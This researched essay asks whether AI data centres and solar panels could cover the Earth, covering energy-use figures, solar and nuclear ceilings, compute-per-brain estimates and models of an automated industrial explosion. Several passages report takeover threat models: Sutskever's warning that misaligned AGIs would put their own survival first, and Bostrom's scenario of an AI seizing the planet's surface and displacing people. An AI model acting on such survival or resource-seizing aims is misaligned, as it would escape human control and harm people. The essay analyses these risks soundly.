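# Could AI computing cover the Earth? Planetary-scale energy use and the place of humanity

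## What is the claim that AI could cover the Earth, and who makes it?

Ilya Sutskever, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI company OpenAI and was for years its chief scientist, once said it was "pretty likely" that the whole surface of the Earth "would be covered with solar panels and data centers". Data centres are buildings full of computers, where AI systems run. Sutskever made the remark in interviews that the director Tonje Hessen Schei filmed between 2016 and 2019 for *iHuman*, a documentary about AI that opened in Amsterdam on 23 November 2019. Piroddi's *iHuman (2019)* prints a transcript containing the remark beside a review. The remark reached a larger audience when the Guardian cut the Sutskever interviews into a short film, *Ilya* (2023), which came out on 2 November 2023 and has drawn more than 650,000 views. Sutskever was speaking at least three years before ChatGPT existed,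 though someone watching the short film the month it came out could easily have taken the remark for a comment on ChatGPT.

Sutskever was talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. He expected the first AGIs to be very large data centres full of specialised processors, using as much energy as ten million homes. Their goals seem to have worried him more than their size. He argued that if AGIs were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their developers and users did not intend, natural selection would favour systems that put their own survival first. He compared the likely result to the way people treat animals. People are fond of animals, he said, but don't ask their permission before building a highway between two cities.

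A race would make this worse, because teams competing to build AGI would have less time to make sure that it cared about people. He compared AGI development to an avalanche. The sentence about solar panels comes next, followed directly by a plea for several countries to build AGI together. "The future is going to be good for the AIs, regardless," he added, saying it would be nice if it were good for humans too.

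Both films are edited, so the order of some of these remarks may be the director's choice. Sutskever also gives no date for the prediction. Elsewhere in *iHuman* he expects dramatically more intelligent systems within 10 or 15 years, which means sometime between 2026 and 2034 counting from the years of filming, but he does not say how long the panels would take after that. He also does not say who would build them or what all the computers would be for. His analogy of the animals and the highway is the closest he comes to describing what would happen to the people living under the panels.

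His later views are harder to reconcile with this remark. By November 2025 he was running a new company, Safe Superintelligence (superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task). He told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview for Patel's podcast, that he did not believe a hundredfold increase in scale would by itself transform everything. He was talking about the training methods of the time, and in the same conversation he still expected strong economic forces to spread AI through the economy. These comments are a reason to give the date when quoting the older remark, though it would be a stretch to call them a retraction.

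Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described something similar much more cheerfully. He was speaking on This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025), an episode of the comedian Theo Von's podcast released on 23 July 2025 and recorded at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters (Fortune, 2025). When Von asked how big data centres needed to be, Altman described visiting a site in Abilene, Texas, where about 5,000 people were building what he expected to be the biggest data centre ever. He said it looked like a computer's motherboard from the air. He guessed that "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time".

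He immediately hedged, saying that the data centres might go into space or that people might build "a big Dyson sphere", a shell or swarm of solar collectors around a star. He did claim to know that the world needs far more compute, the industry's word for processing capacity for running or training AI systems, measured in operations per second. In the short term, he thought this would mean "tiling data centers on Earth". In the long term, it might mean the same or building in space, which sounded cool to him but also really hard.

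Altman expects demand to drive this expansion, because people will want more and more intelligence, and the energy to run it and carry out the plans it comes up with. When Von brought up the water and power that data centres take from the communities around them, Altman's answer was nuclear fusion, the joining of light atoms to release energy. He thought burning a little more gas for now would be a huge win if AI then helped work out the future of energy. He presents the covered Earth as a prospect, while Sutskever's version appears among warnings. But Altman also said that nobody could honestly look at humanity's trajectory without feeling both excited and scared.

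Critics have overstated Altman's claim. The headline of *Future Slop*, a hostile commentary in The Daily Grail, has him saying that we are going to need to tile the entire Earth. Altman said that the world needs more processing power, and he guessed that data centres would end up covering a lot of the world.

The idea predates both men's remarks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces. In his scenario, an AI with nanotech factories covers all of the Earth's surface with solar panels, nuclear reactors, supercomputers and rocket launchers, perhaps within days or weeks, and people die because their habitat is gone. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the space company Blue Origin, also describes a covered planet, but his argument doesn't involve AI. Quartz quotes him as saying that if energy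 use compounds at a few per cent a year for a few hundred years, we would need to cover the Earth's entire surface with solar cells. Bezos treats this as a reason to expand into space.

### Measuring energy on the scale of a planet

Energy is an amount, and power is the rate at which something uses or supplies it. Sutskever's "10 million homes' worth of energy" is a statement about power. An American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts on average over the year, so ten million of them draw about 12 gigawatts (GW). The Abilene site is planned to draw about 1 GW, according to Altman. At full power for a year, or 8,760 hours, it would use about 8,760 gigawatt-hours of energy. Most of the argument about covering the Earth is about average power.

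| Unit | In watts | Roughly what it measures |
|---|---|---|
| kilowatt (kW) | 1,000 | A person in a rich country accounts for 11 kW of energy use, by Bezos's figure |
| gigawatt (GW) | 1 billion | One very large data centre |
| terawatt (TW) | 1,000 GW | Humanity uses about 20 TW |
| petawatt (PW) | 1,000 TW | A civilisation using energy on the scale of its planet: 10 to 100 PW |

The last row comes from the Kardashev scale. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by how much power they use, to help the search for signals from other worlds. His Type I was a civilisation at roughly the Earth's level at the time. Later writers raised the threshold, and Type I now usually means a civilisation whose energy use is comparable to the sunlight that falls on its planet. Type II uses the whole output of its star, which for the Sun is about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and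 Type III uses the output of a galaxy.

The astronomer Carl Sagan proposed a formula for values between the types, K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts. At 20 TW, or 2 × 10¹³ watts, humanity rates about 0.73. Type I starts at 10 PW by this formula. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 0.73 to 1 would take 500 times present power use.

A 500-fold increase in energy use is about nine doublings, so how long it takes depends on the doubling time. It would take about 225 years if energy use doubled every 25 years, and about nine years if it doubled every year.

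Bezos's estimate shows that a large error in area changes the projected date relatively little. According to ThinkProgress, which thinks his argument badly flawed, Bezos says that energy use grows by 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years, that solar cells covering Nevada would meet today's demand, and that in 200 years they would have to cover the whole Earth. Nevada measures about 286,000 square kilometres and the Earth's surface about 510 million, a ratio of nearly 1,800. But growth of 3% a year for 200 years multiplies energy use by only about 370, so the cells would cover a fifth of the planet's surface, an area equal to about 70% of its land. Covering the whole surface, including the oceans, would take about 250 years. Bezos therefore overstates the area by a factor of almost five, but his date is only about fifty years too early. Errors in the growth rate matter much more, which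 is why people who agree that solar cells would eventually cover the Earth can disagree by centuries about when.

### Scale, place and loss

People who repeat Sutskever's sentence as a warning are usually making three claims at once: that energy use will reach a planetary scale, that this will happen on the Earth's surface and not in space, and that people will be worse off for it. These sound like a single claim because the image of a planet under solar panels contains all of them, but each can be true while the others are false.

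Bezos accepts that energy use will keep growing but wants the growth to happen away from Earth, and Altman allowed for the same possibility when he mentioned a Dyson sphere. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, argues that orbit is the better site for AI computing in any case. If they are right, humanity could use far more energy than a Type I civilization while the Earth's surface stayed much as it is.

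How much land AI would take up also depends on its power source. Sutskever spoke of solar panels, which need a lot of land because sunlight is diffuse. Altman spoke of data centres and hoped for fusion. A fusion plant, if anyone builds a practical one, should need far less land than solar panels with the same output, so an economy running on fusion could use several petawatts and leave much of the land open. Even if the energy figures hold, AI would literally cover the Earth only under some assumptions about technology.

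AI computing could grow to a planetary scale without people losing their place. In the future Altman hopes for, people remain the customers who want the intelligence and benefit from it. The Daily Grail finds the idea of living among endless server halls repellent, but people in that future might still be rich, safe and in charge, with as much land for homes and forests as they chose to keep. Whether they would get to choose is a separate question from how many petawatts the machines use.

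People can lose out even if AI computing never covers the Earth. Sutskever himself warned in *iHuman* that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships", which would need no more energy than the world already produces. Nor would an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. That could happen years before solar panels covered the first desert, or without such an expansion ever following.

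People who fear a covered Earth disagree about how it would happen. Bostrom describes a takeover by an AI that tries to get as much as it can of whatever it values. More computing and energy help with nearly any such aim, and after the takeover nobody can stop the AI from using the land. It need not bear people any ill will. As in Sutskever's highway analogy, the harm to people is a side effect of construction.

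People could also lose out through ordinary markets, without any crime or seizure of power. Suppose a company can earn more from a field by filling it with servers than a farmer can by growing wheat, so the farmer sells the field to the company. After enough such sales, land, electricity and food all cost more. People who own land or shares in the AI companies may do very well, but people who live on wages depend on whether anyone still wants to hire them. One speaker in *iHuman* expects that people "will no longer be economically useful for nearly any task". The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted an outcome of this kind, in which machines outbid people for the things people need to live. Solving misalignment would not be enough to prevent this, because every AI system involved could be doing exactly what its owner asked.

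AI computing could damage the climate without a takeover, even if people were prosperous and well governed. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, dark solar panels absorb sunlight that paler ground would have reflected, and any fossil fuel burned adds carbon dioxide. Fusion power would avoid the carbon emissions but still produce heat. Moving the computing into orbit would take most of the heat away from the Earth and ease the competition for land, but it would not protect people from a takeover.

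## How much energy does computing use now, and how much could the planet supply?

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of about 55 GW, or roughly 0.3% of the 20 TW that humanity uses.

That comparison understates data centres' share a little, because the 20 TW includes all the fuel that power stations burn, and much of that fuel's energy escapes as heat before it becomes electricity. The world consumed 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, and data centres used about 1.7% of it. The 1.7% covers every kind of data centre, including those that host websites and stream videos.

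Data centres' electricity use is growing much faster than electricity demand as a whole. It reached 415 TWh in 2024, after growing by 12% a year for five years, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. In 2025 it rose by 17%, while total electricity demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Consumption by data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50%.

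| Year | Electricity use of data centres (TWh) | Average power (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 | 47 |
| 2025 | 485 | 55 |
| 2030, projected | 950 to 1,000 | 108 to 114 |
| 2035, projected | 1,200 | 137 |

The IEA's projection for 2030 has changed little. It expected about 945 TWh in *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres* (April 2025) and 950 TWh a year later. It projected 1,000 TWh in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The figure for 2035 is older and much less certain. It comes from the IEA's 2025 report, as reported in Invezz's *Data centres on track to outpace Japan's electricity usage by 2030*, and the IEA has since said that demand after 2030 could be higher.

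The IEA estimates that the energy an AI system needs for a given task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. But people also keep finding heavier uses. Generating video, or having an AI agent work through a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. So far, these heavier uses and the growing number of users have increased total energy use despite the efficiency gains.

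### What limits building now

The world's data centres have a capacity of about 120 GW, and the IEA expects another 120 GW by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Capacity is about twice average consumption, partly because operators request large grid connections at the start and then take years to fill the buildings with servers. Companies nearly always announce capacity, so their announcements aren't directly comparable with the 55 GW figure for average consumption.

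The IEA also uses satellite images to follow 93 very large sites built for AI. Their capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026, and would reach about 50 GW if their owners finished them all. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, ranked Elon Musk's Colossus 2 as the largest one operating. Its capacity is about 946 MW, close to the 1 GW planned for the Abilene site that Altman visited. Running at full capacity for a year, a site of this size would use almost 2% as much electricity as all data centres used in 2025.

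Supply shortages currently seem to be a tighter constraint than money. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expected them to spend 75% more in 2026, but it left its projection for 2030 almost unchanged because the companies can't get everything they want to buy. A chart in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit.

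The grid is probably the worst of these. Companies have planned far more data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland than the local grids can support, and Asianet Newsable quotes the IEA as saying that some of this capacity will never be built. A solar or wind farm takes one to five years to build, about as long as a very large data centre, but the power lines can take three to five times longer. In some places, local opposition or a moratorium adds to the delay.

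Some developers in the United States have tried to bypass the grid by burning gas on site. Without a grid connection for backup, a site needs spare generators, and the IEA calculates that developers must install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the servers need. Turbines are also scarce because orders rose by 70% in 2025. About a fifth of these gas projects had begun clearing land or building when the agency checked, and it expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large quantities, will probably also stay short until at least the end of 2027.

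These constraints limit how quickly companies can build over the next several years, but the most the planet could supply depends instead on sunlight, land and materials.

### How much power sunlight could supply

The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight 6,371 km in radius, with an area of about 127 million square kilometres. Sunlight at this distance from the Sun carries 1,361 watts per square metre, so the planet intercepts about 173,000 TW, more than 8,000 times what humanity uses.

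Most of this never becomes available to a solar panel. Half the planet is in darkness at any moment, the Sun stands low over much of the rest, and clouds and air reflect or absorb a large part of what arrives. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day, night and the seasons. A good panel converts about 25% of that into electricity, or 50 watts. Dust, heat and resistance in the wiring take another fifth (engineers call the remaining 0.8 the performance ratio), which leaves 40 watts:

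200 W/m² × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 W/m²

The Earth has 149 million square kilometres of land. At 40 watts per square metre, that gives about 6 petawatts (PW), which is about 300 times present human energy use and more than 100,000 times what data centres use. A civilisation that covered every continent and used 6 PW would score 0.98 on Sagan's formula, just short of Type I. Covering the oceans too would bring the total to about 20 PW.

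The 6 PW figure is too high for any real system on land. It assumes that Greenland and Antarctica are sunny and that no land is needed for cities, farms, forests or the data centres themselves. It also leaves out storage. Servers are expensive, so their owners want to run them at night too, but a cheap iron-air battery returns only about 55% of the energy put into it. Running day and night on such batteries takes roughly 35% more panels for the same average power, which cuts 6 PW to about 4.4 PW.

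Better panels could raise the ceiling. The 25% efficiency assumes a cell with two stacked layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very well, with each layer capturing different colours. Laboratory cells of this type have reached 28%, and the theoretical maximum for two layers is about 46%. At that maximum, the land surface would yield 11 PW before storage losses, so better cells could at most roughly double the ceiling unless engineers stack more layers.

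Real solar farms produce much less power per square metre. Their builders leave gaps between the rows so that the panels don't shade each other when the Sun is low, and roads and electrical equipment also take up land. Commercial panels are also somewhat less efficient than 25%. Casey Handmer, a physicist who founded the solar fuel company Terraform Industries, estimates that a data centre drawing 1 GW around the clock would need about 20,000 acres, or 81 square kilometres, nearly all of it for panels. That is 12 watts per square metre, less than a third of the 40 watts above. At this density, covering all land would supply about 1.8 PW.

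At 81 square kilometres per gigawatt, supplying the 55 GW used by today's data centres with solar power would take about 4,500 square kilometres, slightly more than Rhode Island and 0.003% of the world's land. The 1,000 TWh they are projected to use in 2030 would take about 9,200 square kilometres, the size of Cyprus. Supplying all 20 TW of human energy use with solar power would take about 1% of the land.

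### Handmer's answer on paving the Earth

Handmer's company wants to use far more land than that to make fuel. Its plants would use solar electricity to combine carbon dioxide from the air with hydrogen from water, producing synthetic fuel. He estimates that 2 billion acres of panels could give everyone alive as much oil and gas as Americans use. He equates this with 7% of the world's land, but 2 billion acres (about 8.1 million square kilometres) is closer to 5.5%. Either way, it is less land than farming uses and about 1,800 times what today's data centres would need. Making fuel this way could therefore take up much more of the Earth's surface than computing for a long time.

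But in a 2024 essay he writes that AGI seems likely to create an irresistible economic push to cover the whole world, including the oceans, with solar panels. He thought this would take about 20 years at the rate of progress at the time. Solar production was then doubling roughly every 18 months, and meeting his estimate would require similar growth for two decades.

His argument rests on the price of land. He estimates that a 1 GW data centre with its own panels and batteries costs about $60 billion, or $3 million for each of the 20,000 acres. If the developer spends only 3% of the budget on land, that is around $100,000 an acre, which is more than the price of almost any land outside a big city, including the best farmland. Cheaper computers would reduce what a developer could pay for land, but even a tenth as much per acre would outbid many farmers.

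Handmer's calculation about land prices is a good argument that data centres will be able to buy whatever land they need, but it doesn't establish that they will need all of it. He admits that it's hard to imagine the industry making 100 billion processors of the kind it sold in 2024, but finds it equally hard to imagine demand for intelligence running out. His conclusion depends on the second intuition being right.

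### Whether the materials would run out

Anyone building solar power in a hurry would probably use something other than today's glass and silicon panels. One published design, from an analysis of how fast an automated economy could grow, uses a plastic film that machines would roll out over the ground and pin down with steel staples. The film weighs about 100 grams per square metre, slightly more than office paper, and needs to last only a year. Two perovskite layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, absorb the light. The complete system also includes cables, converters, power lines and batteries.

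The table shows how much material this system would need at three sizes, in millions of tonnes. Reserves are deposits that companies could mine profitably now. Resources include deposits that are too poor or too expensive to mine at today's prices.

| Element | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | no figure |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |
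| Tin | 1.2 | 12.4 | 74 | 6.0 | no figure |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Lead | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | at least 2,000 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |
| Zinc | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 | 1,900 |
| Carbon | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | at least 7,500,000 |

Caesium and iodine would run short first. At 100 TW, five times present human energy use, the system would already need more of both than known reserves contain. The iodine shortage would be easier to solve, because seawater contains an enormous amount of iodine and the main obstacle to extracting it is cost. Caesium is harder to find, but only the perovskite layers use it, and designers could probably choose a perovskite without it. Silicon cells would avoid both elements but take more energy to make.

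At 1 PW, the tin and nickel needed also exceed reserves. The tin is in a very thin layer that carries electrons out of the cell, and other oxides can do the same job. The nickel is mostly in the batteries, so a different battery would remove most of the need for it. The copper needed is 884 million tonnes, just within reserves of 980 million.

By the figures in the analysis behind the design, demand for copper would pass the listed resources of 1,500 million tonnes at about 1.7 PW, when panels covered less than a third of the land. The analysis nevertheless concludes that copper would become a limit only after panels had covered most of the land. That holds if one adds the copper that geologists believe is still undiscovered, which the US Geological Survey has put at around 3,500 million tonnes. The total would then be about 5,000 million tonnes, close to what 6 PW requires. Aluminium is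 a more dependable option. It is far more abundant than copper, and motors and transformers wound with it work well, though they are about 1.3 times larger.

The panels' one-year lifetime matters more than the supply of any single element, because the table gives only the material needed to build the system once. Without recycling, an economy running on 6 PW would need the same amount again the next year. Even carbon, which looks unlimited in the table, would last only about 45 years if the plastic came from fossil reserves and nobody reused it. Presumably the builders would switch to longer-lasting panels once they stopped expanding, or recover the metals from the old film. Shortages of particular elements would change the design and slow construction, but they don't seem to make 6 PW impossible.

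### What fission and fusion could add

Nuclear power needs much less land than solar. The Palo Verde plant in Arizona produces up to about 4 GW on 4,000 acres, or nearly 250 watts per square metre, about twenty times as much as Handmer's solar site. At that density, nuclear plants could in principle supply 6 PW from about a sixth of the world's land, not counting the land for uranium mines and data centres.

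Conventional fission reactors would use up the known recoverable uranium in about two years at 20 TW, and in less than three days at 6 PW. Geologists have identified roughly 8 million tonnes that companies could recover at a reasonable cost, and an ordinary reactor needs nearly 200 tonnes of mined uranium to supply 1 GW for a year.

Breeder reactors could make this uranium last much longer. Ordinary reactors use mainly uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, while a breeder converts the common uranium-238 into fuel and needs about one tonne of uranium per gigawatt-year. At that rate, the same 8 million tonnes would supply 6 PW for about 16 months. The oceans hold around 4.5 billion tonnes of dissolved uranium, enough for some 750 years, but nobody extracts it on a commercial scale, and few countries have kept a breeder running for long.

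Fusion has a much larger fuel supply. If plants could run on deuterium alone, a heavy form of hydrogen, seawater contains enough to supply 6 PW for tens of millions of years. The designs closest to working also need tritium, which operators would have to make from lithium, a much scarcer fuel. Nobody has yet built a fusion plant that supplies electricity to customers. Large nuclear plants of either kind take years to build, a serious disadvantage compared with a film that a machine can unroll in a day. The heat they release would also become a problem long before the deuterium ran out.

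Nuclear plants could still supply power in places with little sun. Hydroelectric and wind power are too limited to supply much of a petawatt economy's power. Fossil fuels are finite and damage the climate.

### How many minds 6 PW could run

A current AI server with eight processors draws about 12 kW and performs about 30 PFLOP/s, or 3 × 10¹⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps such as multiplications) per second. So 6 PW would power 500 billion such servers, which together would perform 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations per second.

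To convert this into a number of minds, we need to estimate how much computing a brain does. Joe Carlsmith, who studied the question for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020, concluded that 1 PFLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software. On that estimate, one server matches 30 brains, and 6 PW would power 15 trillion brain-equivalents, or about 1,800 for every person alive. A full-time employee works around 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so each brain-equivalent, running continuously, would also match the hours of more than four employees.

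Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, from 0.01 to 100 PFLOP/s, because neuroscientists don't know how much of the detail in a brain matters for thinking. The estimate is low if a signal passing between two neurons counts as one simple operation, and higher if each neuron does a lot of processing internally.

| Computing needed to match one brain | Power per brain-equivalent | Brain-equivalents on 6 PW | For each living person |
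|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 PFLOP/s | 4 W | 1.5 quadrillion | about 180,000 |
| 1 PFLOP/s | 400 W | 15 trillion | about 1,800 |
| 100 PFLOP/s | 40 kW | 150 billion | about 18 |

Handmer made a similar calculation and also arrived at about 150 billion. He used the full 173,000 TW that the Earth intercepts, without losses, which is 29 times 6 PW. But he rated each processor at 60 trillion operations per second for 700 watts, which makes his hardware about 29 times less efficient than the server above. (AI systems can use low-precision arithmetic, which chips do much faster.) The two differences cancel almost exactly, so the remaining gap comes from his assumption that a brain performs 100 PFLOP/s.

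The uncertainty matters most for smaller populations of AI systems. Running one brain-equivalent for each of the 8.2 billion people alive would take about 3.3 TW at 1 PFLOP/s per brain. Solar farms of the kind Handmer describes would need 266,000 square kilometres to supply that, roughly the area of New Zealand. Nobody can yet rule out either end of Carlsmith's range. At the low end, the same population would take 33 GW, less than data centres already use. At the high end, it would take 330 TW, and the solar farms would cover about 18% of the world's land.

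These figures all use the server's peak speed, which real programs rarely reach. A brain-equivalent here measures only raw processing, not whether anyone has written software that thinks as well as a person on that hardware. A badly designed AI system could need many brain-equivalents to do one person's work.

### Landauer's limit and the efficiency of computers

All the numbers above are based on today's servers, but computers have been getting more efficient for decades. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so by Carlsmith's central estimate it is about 20 times as efficient as the server. Machines as efficient as the brain could run 300 trillion brain-equivalents on 6 PW.

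Physics allows far more than that. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information has a minimum energy cost. A bit can be 0 or 1 before the erasure, and afterwards it is always 0, whichever it was. The memory has gone from two possible states to one, so its entropy (roughly, the number of ways its parts could be arranged) has fallen. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must take up at least as much entropy as the memory lost, in the form of heat. The minimum is

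E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit.

The server draws 12 kW to perform 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, or 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Each operation erases many bits because the processor discards intermediate results. If it erases about 1,000, a rough guess for low-precision arithmetic, Landauer's minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, and the server uses about 140,000 times as much. Engineers are unlikely to close the whole gap, because reliable circuits need signals well above thermal noise and chips use much of their energy to move data.

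Still, a gap of this size makes it hard to conclude that a large amount of computing would cover the planet. At Landauer's limit, under the same assumptions, the 15 trillion brain-equivalents would need about 43 GW, less than data centres drew on average in 2025. Anyone who expects panels over every continent has to assume that demand for computing, from people or machines, will keep growing even after efficiency has improved enormously.

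Running the computers colder would lower the limit, since it is proportional to temperature, but on Earth the refrigerators would use at least as much energy as the computers saved. Reversible computing is more promising in principle. Landauer's argument applies only to erasing information, and in 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation and then clear its intermediate results by running the steps backwards instead of erasing them. Such a machine could go below Landauer's limit if it ran slowly enough, though no reversible computer yet competes with ordinary chips.

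## How fast could an automated economy grow to planetary size?

Solar panels on all the world's land could supply 6 PW, about 109,000 times the 55 GW that data centres averaged in 2025. Data centres' power use would have to double about 16.7 times to reach that level.

If data centres' electricity use kept doubling every five years, roughly the pace the IEA projects up to 2030, it would reach 6 PW in about 84 years, after about 17 doublings. But the IEA's figures for 2030 and 2035 imply growth of only 4% to 5% a year between those years, and at that pace reaching 6 PW would take 250 to 320 years.

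Covering the Earth with computing within a few decades would therefore require much faster economic growth. The usual argument for expecting such growth is that AI will eventually run robots well enough to replace human workers, and that robots, unlike human workers, can be manufactured by other robots.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make this argument in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They use "industrial explosion" to mean very fast growth in physical production, driven by robot factories that build more and better robot factories. They expect it to come in three stages.

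In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them. It could also reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would raise physical output about tenfold, with roughly 2x from better individual work, 3x from better-run firms and 2x from office workers moving into manual jobs. This gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently a person can work.

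In the second stage, robots replace the workers. No single robot has to be able to copy itself. A network of factories only has to make all the parts and machines that go into another such network. They have two ways of estimating how long the first doublings would take:

- US manufacturing in 2022 added value equal to about half of what its factories and machines were worth. If all that output had been new factories and machines, the sector could have copied itself in about two years. They expect AI management to cut this to a year or less.
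- A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night might do $240,000 worth of work a year, which would repay its price in five months. But somebody also has to build the new factories, and this pushes the doubling time up to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineering might bring it back to about one.

The note's main text gives an estimate of about a year, while an appendix ends with "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

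The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build almost any structure. Smaller things generally reproduce faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought takes days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time for robots. A calculation based on experience curves, which track how costs fall as production grows, can also give this range. It is much less reliable, because the final doubling time could be a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on which industry's curve one uses. The animals are better evidence that fast self-copying is possible, although they don't have to carry out industrial processes such as smelting aluminium.

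Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start later than the intelligence explosion, their term for AI rapidly improving AI. AI can learn cognitive work from existing documents and recordings, while data about physical work is expensive to collect. Growth should also be slower at first. They estimate that AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years and that algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, compared with one to four years for robots. A company can also run millions of copies of a good AI system at once after training it, but it would need years to build a million robots, even after perfecting the first.

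### The von Neumann growth rate

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder argues that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, even without new inventions. Binder has a PhD in physics and works at the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The article summarises his longer technical series on the same subject, also published in 2026.

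The central quantity in the series is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The simplest example is an economy whose only product is a machine that makes more machines. If 100 machines make 60 new ones a year and 15 wear out, the number of machines can grow by 45% a year.

A real economy has hundreds of products, and each sector needs goods from many others. Government statisticians record these purchases in input-output tables, which show, for instance, how much electricity, ore and machining go into a given value of aluminium. Binder used the American tables for 2017, together with data on the buildings and equipment each industry holds. When all sectors grow at the same rate g and people consume nothing, their output has to satisfy

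x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of each sector, A gives the goods that a sector uses up per unit of output, D the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and B the buildings and equipment it must own. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the largest g that such an economy can sustain, along with the mix of sectors that achieves it.

To replace the workers, Binder adds robots and computing to the tables. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. For computing he uses Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's processing power, by which one server could replace more than a hundred employees. These are his main results:

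| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as they do now | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Same, with plants run at an emergency pace | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Same, with costlier mining and construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Same, with every plant running 168 hours a week | 0.95 | 9 months |

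The growth rates are continuous, so 0.59 a year means growing by about 80% in a year. Binder finds that paying for the robots and computers barely slows growth, even if they cost ten times as much.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that wear out. Building more factories is of little use when nobody is available to work in them. An automated economy could reinvest much more. Binder calculates that it would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output.

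He thinks these rates are too low, because companies designed their 2017 production methods around expensive human labour. A steel mill from 1947 needed far more workers than a modern one but less machinery for each tonne of steel, so it is a better model for an economy with cheap robots and a shortage of machines. Choosing the best methods from several decades, removing offices and building less durable equipment shortens his estimated doubling time to between four and eight months. He expects better management to add only a little. American plants at the 90th percentile get about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of the spread between good and bad plants. The threefold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from better-run firms looks high by comparison.

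All these results assume that machines can do every job production needs, as Vasco Grilo pointed out in an Effective Altruism Forum comment on Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. Grilo thinks the calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, and Binder frames the question in roughly the same way, asking what happens to the economy if AI reaches this level.

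### The slow start

Today's economy couldn't grow at the von Neumann rate as soon as robots became good enough, because it has many shops, homes and hospitals but too few of the machine tools that make other machines. The second part of Binder's series estimates how long the transition would take, using a simpler model with 71 sectors that keeps people's consumption at its present level.

Machinery and metal production double within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would need. Electricity takes longest to double, at 2.4 years if plants run day and night and new ones start work immediately, or about four years with more realistic construction times. The next doubling takes about two more years. By year four the economy has around 20 million robots. Converting existing buildings saves a few months at most, since most are already in use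 and houses are poorly suited to manufacturing.

This is the fastest possible path, and it assumes a planner who knows exactly what to build and in what order. Real investors would make mistakes, and Binder expects them to bid against each other for machinery and builders, which would make physical goods more expensive at first. But companies would probably have built a lot of robots and chip factories before full automation, which would shorten the transition. Investors also wouldn't need to commit much of the economy. In a rougher version of the model, putting only 0.1% of national output into a self-copying robot sector still doubles total output in about twelve years.

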